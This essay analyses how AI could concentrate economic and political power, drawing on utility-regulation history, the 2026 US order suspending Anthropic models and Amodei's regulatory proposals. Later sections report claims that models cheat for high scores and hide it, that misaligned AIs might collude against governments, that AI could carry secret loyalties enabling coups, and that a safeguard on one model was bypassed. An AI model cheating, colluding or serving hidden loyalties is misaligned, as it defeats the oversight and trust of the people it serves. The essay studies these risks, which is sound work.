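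Diario Popular lists several reasons to be cautious about the estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. METR measured progress with tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI automates more of the research.

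Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that publishing the causes of the acceleration might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, rivals could copy the acceleration as well as the models it produces.

A doubled pace does not show that φ is above 1, because progress could speed up once and then continue steadily at the new pace. The doubling also widens the time gap between developers only if the others do not speed up in the same way. If they all do, and followers stay four months behind, those four months will represent twice as much progress as before.

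### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If the gap did widen, the leader would still have to turn it into wealth or force. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines a route that needs no aggression. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output. A larger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson's equation is the φ = 2 case above, with national output in place of capability. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

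Trade explains why, in Hadshar's account, anyone who outgrew the world would have to start with more than half of its output. If the United States, which produces about a quarter, stopped trading, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might lift the American share above half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from one-third to eight-thirds, the American share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

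No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks the leading country might accept this if its economy was doubling every year or faster, because it would soon make up the loss. It could also end its trade with the others gradually.

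Davidson takes copying more seriously. AI that supplies thinking is most useful where there are people, factories and raw materials for it to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. He imagines German workers using American AI to build robots in German factories. If several American companies were competing to sell the AI, German firms might keep most of the gain. Engineers in Germany could also take the robots apart to copy them. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making very profitable sales. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's restrictions on chip exports.

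Theft could undo such an effort. One commenter on the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that secrets would leak much less once AI did all the research, because no human would know them and no human spy could join the team. That may be right about a fully automated laboratory, but Anthropic's figures suggest that none exists yet. Until one does, people will know the secrets. A thief can also copy a model's weights without understanding them.

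The same commenter thought that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. That exception is large, because rivals who believed the argument would have a strong reason to attack or impose an embargo early, before the leader could defend itself. A country that imports its chips would be very vulnerable to an embargo. The leader could also sabotage its rivals, and Davidson mentions cyberattacks as one way for a company to prolong its lead.

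He considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first have to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then need more than half of the world's *physical capital*, meaning buildings, machines and other equipment. The world has about $400 trillion of this, far too much to buy.

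The company would therefore have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the machines double every month, it ends with $512 trillion worth, which is more than everyone else has. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would double only about once a year in the period just after AI matches people at all work. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

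Davidson later added that a company in this position would probably have AI well beyond human level, so its machines might multiply faster than he had assumed. The company would still have to build mines, factories and power stations on land that some government controls. Davidson notes that the government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, since anyone with that much industry could use it to make weapons.

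## How governments restrain suppliers, from railways to AI

Governments have intervened against suppliers much weaker than the company Davidson imagines. Over the past 150 years, American legislatures and courts have told railways, warehouses, power companies and telephone companies whom to serve, how much to charge and how large they could grow. Most of these measures took years to work, but in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models in a single evening.

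### Duties to serve and limits on price

In the early 1870s much of the Midwest's grain passed through fourteen Chicago warehouses. Nine firms controlled them and agreed on prices with one another every year. Illinois set a maximum charge in 1871, but two owners, Ira Munn and George Scott, refused to obey it and argued that the state was taking their property.

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court sided with the state. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that people who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control over it. English judges had long applied the same principle to ferries and inns. Waite added that if a legislature abused this power, voters, not judges, should correct it.

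States could not regulate railway journeys that crossed their borders, so Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. It required railways to charge reasonable rates, publish them and stop giving secret rebates to favoured shippers. It also created a commission to enforce these duties. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. Congress gave it that power in 1906.

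State commissions later applied similar controls to electricity. They usually let a company collect

operating costs + *r* × *B*,

where *B* is the value of its plant and equipment and *r* is a fair rate of return. If a company has $1 billion of plant, a permitted return of 8% and operating costs of $120 million, it may collect $200 million a year. If it sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents.

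This formula rewards the company for owning more plant. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a company whose permitted return exceeds its cost of borrowing will invest more than it needs to. An AI developer under the same rule would have a reason to buy too many chips.

### Holding companies

Samuel Insull built a group of power companies that spread from Chicago across much of the United States. He controlled it through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies.

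Suppose a power company has assets of $1 billion and raised half the money from bonds and non-voting shares. The voting shares are worth $500 million, so $250 million buys half of them, which is enough for control. If a holding company raises that $250 million in the same way, $62.5 million is enough to control the holding company. With a second holding company on top, $15.6 million is enough to control the $1 billion in assets.

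Losses multiply too. If the power company's assets lose a quarter of their value, the voting shares of both holding companies become worthless. Insull's main holding company collapsed in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. Juries later acquitted him of fraud.

Holding companies charged their own power companies for engineering and management, and customers paid these charges through their bills. State commissions had missed much of this, and no single state could examine a whole group. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 therefore told a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to simplify the groups. The act generally confined each group to a single connected system, and allowed at most two layers of holding companies above a power company. The number of registered holding companies fell from more than 200 in 1938 to 18 about twenty years later. Congress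 repealed the act in 2005.

The AI industry also has overlapping ownership. Amazon and Google, for example, each own part of Anthropic and rent computers to it. A regulator who looked only at what Anthropic charges for tokens might not notice that much of the profit was going to Amazon and Google.

### Forced access

Judges have sometimes ordered the owner of a bottleneck to share it. In the early twentieth century, about two dozen railways met at St Louis, but a group of fourteen controlled the bridges over the Mississippi and the stations on either side. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court told the group to admit any other railway on fair terms or be broken up.

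*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) is closer to the disputes over AI. Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of those towns set out to run their own electricity services, it refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. The Supreme Court ruled four to three that this was an illegal use of monopoly power.

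The court limited such duties in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its local telephone network with rivals, and a customer of one rival complained that Verizon had served that rival badly. The court held that such poor service, even if it broke the statute, did not violate antitrust law. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that forced sharing can discourage companies from investing in valuable facilities, and that judges are poorly equipped to set the terms. He distinguished *Otter Tail* partly because the company in that case already sold the same service to other customers.

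OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor resembled Otter Tail's refusal because Cursor was both a customer and a competitor. But Otter Tail had a monopoly in its towns, while Cursor could buy models from several other developers. A developer that keeps its best model in-house would be in an even stronger legal position, because it has no existing customers for that model. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell any model they use internally would therefore almost certainly need a new statute.

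### Break-up and public ownership

The US Justice Department sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies, and kept its long-distance business. Officials divided it there because several companies could compete to carry long-distance calls, but they all needed the local wires, and AT&T, as the owner of those wires, had an incentive to obstruct its rivals.

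AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to roughly half by the mid-1990s, but the separation did not last. One of the seven original regional companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and four of the seven are now part of that company.

Breaking up an AI developer would be easier in one respect, because each successor could have a full copy of the weights, but the successors would still have to divide the chips and staff. By the earlier calculation, a developer whose training budget is halved ends up about six months behind where it would have been. If only one leader were broken up, a rival or a foreign developer might take its place.

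Governments can also compete with private suppliers. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods and sell electricity in a poor region of the South. The TVA charged households 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours each month and less after that, when the national average was about 5.5 cents. President Franklin Roosevelt called it a yardstick for judging private companies' prices.

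Private companies said the yardstick was unfair. The TVA did not pay federal income tax, could borrow cheaply, and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. These were real advantages, so private companies could not afford to cut their prices as much as the TVA's prices suggested. But customers did get cheaper power. In 1939, the largest private supplier in the area sold its Tennessee business to the TVA and local public bodies for nearly $79 million.

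### When regulation protected the supplier

Insull himself had asked for regulation in 1898, when he told other electricity executives that each city should give one company an exclusive franchise and that the state should fix its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. Competing companies were then digging up the same streets to lay duplicate cables, so the public stood to gain something too. But customers could not switch suppliers, and investors faced much less risk.

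Economists later questioned whether customers had gained much from state regulation. George Stigler and Claire Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962) compared states with and without commissions and found no significant effect on electricity prices. Gregg Jarrell's *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978) found that the first states to adopt regulation had started with low prices and profits, and that both rose afterwards. One would expect this pattern if companies had sought regulation to escape competition.

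Suppliers have also used fear to attack a rival technology. In the late 1880s Edison sold direct current, and George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which could travel much further at high voltage. In 1888 Edison's company issued a pamphlet warning that Westinghouse's system was dangerous. With help from Edison's laboratory, the engineer Harold Brown killed dogs with alternating current in front of audiences. He also campaigned for a low legal limit on its voltage. New York later used Westinghouse generators for the first electric chair. In 1889 Edison wrote in the *North American Review* that he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether.

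The danger was real, and in October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, in view of a large crowd. Cities could deal with the danger by burying wires and improving insulation, while the ban Edison wanted would have removed his main competitor. Legislatures did not adopt the ban, and alternating current became the standard within a few years. Edison's campaign shows that a company can describe a real hazard and still propose a remedy that mainly serves itself.

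### What the tools require

All these tools worked best when the supplier could not move, one government had authority where it operated, and officials could understand its product, which changed slowly. Some layers of the AI industry meet these conditions, but others do not.

| Condition | Why it mattered | Chips and data centres | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assets | Owners could not leave, and officials could value the plant | Mostly present, though chips age quickly | Absent, because weights are a file |
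| One territory | A single authority could bind supplier and customers | Present for each site | Absent, because people use hosted models across borders |
| A slowly changing product | A price stayed sensible after a long hearing | Partly present | Absent |
| Officials who understand the product | They could tell good service from bad | Mostly present | Weak, because developers hold most of the evidence |

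AI is changing fast enough to defeat ordinary price control. An electricity rate case can easily take most of a year. Du estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years, so a price based on today's costs would be almost twice the market price if it took effect a year from now. For flagship models, which get better while their prices hold steady, officials would have to decide how much of each improvement customers should pay for.

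A duty to serve adapts better to AI, and it can still let suppliers turn some customers away for safety. Railways carried dangerous goods, and in 1908 Congress had the Interstate Commerce Commission write rules for transporting explosives. An AI supplier could likewise publish its reasons for refusing access and apply them equally to competitors.

### The government's actions in 2026

Anthropic and the Pentagon first clashed over a contract, which Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on other terms and, when Anthropic refused, labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, dates the label to April in one passage and to March in another. March seems right, because Amodei sent his staff an angry message about the label that month. The confusion may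 come from a congressional hearing in April, when defence secretary Pete Hegseth attacked Amodei.

OpenAI accepted a contract that let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, with language noting that current law and policy did not allow the uses Anthropic objected to. According to Kahn, many consumers then dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon as a customer, at some loss to itself, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

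The second clash began when someone found a way around some of the safeguards on Fable 5. Kahn, citing Politico, reports that officials first asked Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily and that he declined. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order by letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter, so the company is not the only source for it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone but kept its other models available.

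Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 100 independent security experts made a similar argument in an open letter. They may well have been right, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not properly compare the two sides' arguments.

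Reports differ on how long the restrictions lasted, mainly because their counts end at different events. The last two dates in the table come from the company's notice of 30 June, which Willison (2026) reproduced.

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the order and disables both models | 0 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department tells Anthropic that it will relax the controls on Mythos 5 | 14 |
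| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic is due to begin restoring access | 19 |

Kahn's "two weeks" therefore covers the time up to the first concession, while the "about three weeks" in other accounts rounds the length of the whole interruption. Kahn says the government lifted the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic had also sent technical staff to Washington, then put a co-founder and its new head of policy in charge of the talks.

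Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No public order required this, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor refuse a voluntary request and then receive a compulsory one.

### Who had the last word

In these months, the US government had the final say over access to American frontier models. It could stop a release by letter or by request, without passing a law on AI or holding a hearing. However, this was mostly a power to block. The government did not get Anthropic to write the contract the Pentagon wanted, and it could not withdraw open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

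Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this way of governing "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than rules made under a statute. The Interstate Commerce Act was slow to take effect, but a railway that lost a case under it received reasons and could appeal.

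Discretion also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Kahn notes that other technology companies courted President Trump with donations and praise, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had become the largest single donor to a political fund supporting him. Anthropic had conspicuously refused to do anything similar. Politics may have affected how harshly officials treated each company, but OpenAI still had to limit GPT-5.6 despite Brockman's donations.

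The immediate loss to users abroad was modest, because they could use Anthropic's older models or switch to another supplier. The precedent is more worrying. The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived, so it covered a German engineer in Boston as well as one in Berlin. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not easily tell them apart from foreign users. If suppliers learn to verify nationality reliably, a future order could shut out foreigners while Americans keep their access, and there would be less pressure within the United States to lift it.

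Foreign users also lack the remedy that Waite recommended in 1877, because they cannot vote in American elections. The old rules imposing a duty to serve protected people within a government's own territory. A hospital in another country would have no equivalent body to appeal to if the US government ordered its supplier to cut it off.

### Proposals for AI

Some scholars want to adapt the utility tools to AI. Goldstein and Salib summarise proposals to regulate AI companies' prices and products, fund competitors or a public option, and impose democratic control over how the companies are run. Supporters want governments to act early, because a company that is already a monopoly would have more money and influence to resist such measures.

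Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now. They think price and quality rules would be especially harmful in an industry where companies are competing hard and improving quickly. Their case against price controls is strong, because a sensible price is hard to set. It is weaker against a duty to serve competitors, because the supplier could still choose its prices as long as it charged similar customers the same.

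A public option would work like the TVA. Konwinski's research commons is one version, and a government could also offer hosted access to an open-weight model at cost. That would cap what private suppliers could charge for ordinary work. It would do less to limit prices for frontier models, because a public laboratory would struggle to keep up. A service run by the US government also wouldn't protect anyone against that government's orders, so users abroad would get more security from a service that their own government ran on its own chips.

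The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had earlier proposed something between voluntary commitments and a government agency, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create an expert agency with powers over competition and data as well as safety.

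In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should set binding rules for frontier models, somewhat as they do for aircraft. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing would have to pass tests by a government agency or an authorised private evaluator. The government could block a release only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. He also asked for safeguards against political favouritism, and wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with AI alone. So Anthropic objected to the order of 12 June because it lacked a fair process, not because the government would have a power to block releases.

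He went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describe them as follows:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
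2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A powerful new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to develop its successors.
5. Developers could not train or use models beyond certain levels of capability until their safety measures had improved to match.

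Amodei welcomed the White House accord but does not think it is enough, since even one company breaking its promises could endanger the public. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and to leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. He also wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, end Chinese customers' remote use of data centres, and act more firmly against distillation.

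The five principles are meant to prevent accidents and misuse. None of them limits prices or obliges a developer to serve anyone, so they would do little for a customer who was overcharged or refused. They would, however, give the government a regular legal process for something it did by letter in June.

Anthropic has adopted weaker forms of some of these rules. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, and it postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which would recover some of the lost time. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

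Some critics want much stricter limits. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers both a ban and a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Other critics think Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic more than the public. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and complicated compliance. He compares the proposals to letting makers of patented drugs design the approval process for cheap copies.

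The effect depends heavily on which developers the rules cover. If testing costs $10 million per model, it adds 0.2% to the cost of a $5 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $20 million one.

That is why David Sacks has concentrated on the threshold. In October he said that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as accepting that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models use around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks also believes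 that a start-up adapting an open-weight model above the threshold would inherit all the duties.

Training a model at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs roughly $14 million. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used in 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the work takes about 7 million chip-hours at $2 each. A ten-person start-up could not usually afford to train such a model from scratch, but a well-funded young company could. If the computing that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the same amount of computing will cost less than $500,000 in ten years. Sacks is therefore right that a fixed threshold would eventually cover many small companies, unless Congress raised it or added a second test. California's 2025 law is better designed because it starts at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual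 revenue above $500 million.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Amodei proposed slowing the race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf does not think an industry should design its own regulation.

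Amodei answers mainly by pointing to Anthropic's record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the company had always argued for well-considered regulation, even when people accused it of regulatory capture. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that he said in the second essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The delay to its next model is some evidence of this. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* cites a CNBC report that the shares rose about 9% that day, though share prices can move for many reasons.

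His motives matter less than the effects of each rule, some of which oppose others. Evaluators inside the company, limits on the most capable models and the waiting period would fall mainly on the leaders. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and has to wait 75 days with each new model, while a follower outside the law does not. If each wait delays the leader's next model by the full 75 days, the follower catches up within two generations. In practice the leader could keep working with its older models, so it would lose less time.

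Stronger measures against distillation would make it harder for followers to stay close to the leaders, because learning from the leaders' models seems to be one of the main ways they do so. Export controls would keep Chinese developers, who make many of the best open-weight models, short of chips. Amodei defends both as ways to preserve the American lead over China so that companies have time to be careful. They may achieve that, but they would also protect Anthropic from some of the competitors that limit what it can charge, much as a ban on alternating current would have protected Edison.

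## What would make concentrated control last

Rules that hold back a developer's competitors could help it stay ahead, but leading a market gives it far less power than general control would. Gaining general control and keeping it are separate problems. If a group has a 10% chance of gaining control and a 20% chance of then holding it for 50 years, the chance of both is 2%. A step that helps with one problem can make the other harder. For example, a plotter who shares his best AI with several generals may win their support, but he also equips the people best placed to remove him.

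How long control lasts depends heavily on the yearly risk of losing it. If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 98% | 95% | 61% |

A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has about an even chance of falling within 14 years. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, reaching even odds takes almost 140 years.

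To cut the risk that far, a ruler would have to deal with nearly every cause of collapse. Suppose the 5% yearly risk consists of 2 percentage points from foreign enemies, 2 from coups and revolts, and 1 from failed successions. AI that prevented all coups and revolts would cut the yearly risk to 3%, which would raise the chance of lasting 50 years only from 8% to 22%.

Nobody knows the yearly risk that a regime relying on AI would fall. Someone who thought 5% and 0.5% equally likely should give it a 43% chance of lasting 50 years. If it did last that long, the odds would be about ten to one that its yearly risk was 0.5%.

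Concentrated control could outlast everyone who holds it, because power can stay concentrated after a ruler falls. This happened in India when the Crown replaced the East India Company.

### Why rulers have needed other people

No dictator can patrol a city, run its power stations and collect its taxes alone. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". Dean Ball runs a team at OpenAI that studies how AI might change free societies, though he writes that his views are his own. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), he takes up Hume's remark and argues that political power has always rested on soldiers, police and officials willing to serve, and on people willing to pay taxes. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could remove the need for all these people, who might then keep the vote but lose most of their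 power.

Selectorate theory explains why the number of people a ruler needs affects how he treats everyone else. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in office.

Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on keeping his coalition loyal. If he needs 1,000 officers and officials, he can give each of them $1 million, but 10 million voters would get only $100 each. The voters may well prefer that he spend the money on schools and roads, which people outside the coalition can use too. By this reasoning, AI that replaced officers and officials would shrink the coalition and weaken the leader's reasons to provide anything for the public.

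The logic is persuasive, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In 2008, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reworked the original statistical tests and found that much of the apparent effect of coalition size disappeared when they controlled properly for democracy.

The other half of the problem is where a ruler gets his money, which researchers have studied in oil-producing countries. According to the *resource curse* theory, a government that lives on oil revenue can keep taxes low, buy off opponents and pay for a large security force, so it has less need to bargain with its citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries with more oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

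Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over the foreign oil companies that had kept much of the revenue. If they are right, AI revenue would free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government could tax or own the AI. Political institutions also matter. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

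Even oil states have needed workers and soldiers. In 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut output from nearly 6 million barrels a day to under 1 million by year's end. The Shah left Iran in January 1979, and his government fell in February after the army declared itself neutral.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove the incentive for states and companies to invest in people, which oil never quite did. Once AI supplies the labour, they write, education and health will no longer bring in revenue. Hadshar makes a similar point about governments, which now benefit from healthy and contented citizens because they work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, it would have a weaker selfish reason to look after everyone else.

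Mass dependence on AI could develop without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. An organisation that kept people in jobs a machine could do better would be outcompeted by one that automated them. Companies that gained from automation could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in its favour. In this account, people might lose power without any individual gaining it, so mass dependence on AI does not by itself put anyone in control.

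One objection to the intelligence curse is that an AI company may run out of buyers if its customers lose their wages, whereas an oil state can sell its oil abroad. This would be a serious problem for a company that sells to households, but would matter less to one that sells to the state, other companies and rich investors, or to a government that uses the AI for its own purposes.

Voters could also act while they still have leverage. Drago and Laine recommend spreading AI among ordinary people and strengthening democratic institutions. A legislature might guarantee everyone an income or a share in AI companies, but the guarantee would last only as long as institutions enforced it.

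### Conditions for stability

Stead and Hobbs describe several ways in which power could become entrenched. Loyal AI might replace the generals, officials or directors who can now remove a leader, and a lead in AI might stop foreign rivals from posing a challenge. Taken with the history of how regimes have fallen, their list suggests six conditions:

1. exclusive or clearly superior access to AI;
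2. little need for human cooperation;
3. AI that reliably obeys the controller;
4. command of force;
5. no outside rival able to intervene;
6. an answer to succession and internal splits.

A regime can last without meeting all of these conditions. North Korea has survived since 1948 with poor technology and a large army of conscripts. But each condition would remove at least one way rulers have lost power.

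A controller could secure better access than anyone else by keeping its best models in-house, protecting the weights and buying most of the world's chips. It would lose that advantage if someone leaked or stole the weights, or if an open-weight model caught up. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that if a developer held back very powerful AI for safety reasons, it might well leak or be stolen. A thief would still need enough chips to run a stolen model on a large scale, but even a few copies would help opponents look for weaknesses in the controller's systems.

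The need for human cooperation falls more slowly than the number of jobs. If machines did 99% of the work of supplying electricity but only people could repair the transformers, those few repairers could still shut down everything, as Iran's oil workers nearly did. But a ruler can pay or watch 1,000 people much more easily than a million. The condition is fully met only when AI and robots can maintain the whole system that keeps them running, including the mines and chip factories.

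AI will reliably obey its controller only if someone first solves the *alignment problem*, which means finding a way to make AI systems do what the people in charge of them intend. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano doubts that anyone has solved it. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can.

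A would-be dictator who relied on misaligned AI might lose power to it. Cotra adds that if two rival armies both depended on misaligned AI, the AI systems might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

AI that works perfectly could still obey the wrong person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) distinguishes AI that openly serves the head of an institution from AI with a secret loyalty to someone else. A president who bought his AI soldiers from a company would have to be sure that its engineers had not kept control of them. He could ask outside experts to inspect the systems, but the experts might discover what he was planning. Training AI to obey the law, as Cotra proposes, would protect the public only if the controller could not retrain it.

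Control of an army often depends on whether soldiers obey at the critical moment. In August 1991 the plotters who detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. Their coup collapsed on the third day, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. However, Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of the way. A small force of obedient machines might do the same. This would be much harder if the armed forces were divided into several separate commands, each with its own AI from a different supplier.

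Foreign powers can remove a ruler who is secure at home, as Tanzanian troops did when they drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. Nuclear weapons protect a regime well against invasion, but they also protect its rivals. A nuclear-armed dictator might therefore be safe within his own borders and still have no way to control the rest of the world.

A group that shares control of an AI has to keep agreeing about who commands it, and each member may try to take sole control. Both three-man alliances that dominated Rome in the first century BC ended in civil war between their members. The second war made Octavian the first emperor, so the split left power more concentrated than before.

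### Three possible controllers

| Condition | A company alone | A company allied with a head of government | An autocracy that leads in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior access | Possible while its secrets and chip supply are safe | Easier, because the government can restrain other developers | Assumed, but it must keep its lead |
| Little need for people | Weak, since it needs staff, land and electricity | Weak until AI replaces officials and soldiers | Weak at first, though refusal is more dangerous |
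| Obedient AI | Best placed, because it trains the AI | Uncertain, because the AI may favour one partner | Depends on who trains and checks the AI |
| Command of force | Missing | Present while soldiers accept the orders | Present |
| No outside rival | Missing, starting with its own government | Other countries remain | Other countries remain, some with nuclear weapons |
| Succession and splits | Directors, shareholders and founders may disagree | Elections, and each partner's ambitions | The leader's death, and factions |

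A company acting alone would have to hide its intentions until it was too strong to stop. It could gain armed force without building its own by supplying the army or police with AI that was secretly loyal to the company. But this would require the government to adopt the company's systems widely, fail to detect the loyalty and keep no adequate alternative. Staff who learned of the plan could also report it.

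An alliance with a head of government would give an AI company the powers it most lacks. The company could supply AI, while its partner could order competitors to stop, classify the work as secret and command the army. Hadshar shows how this might develop using an invented company, Apex AI. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security and its AI advisers. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster and he gives up. By 2035, executives at Apex and the company it merged with could seize the council openly but do not need to.

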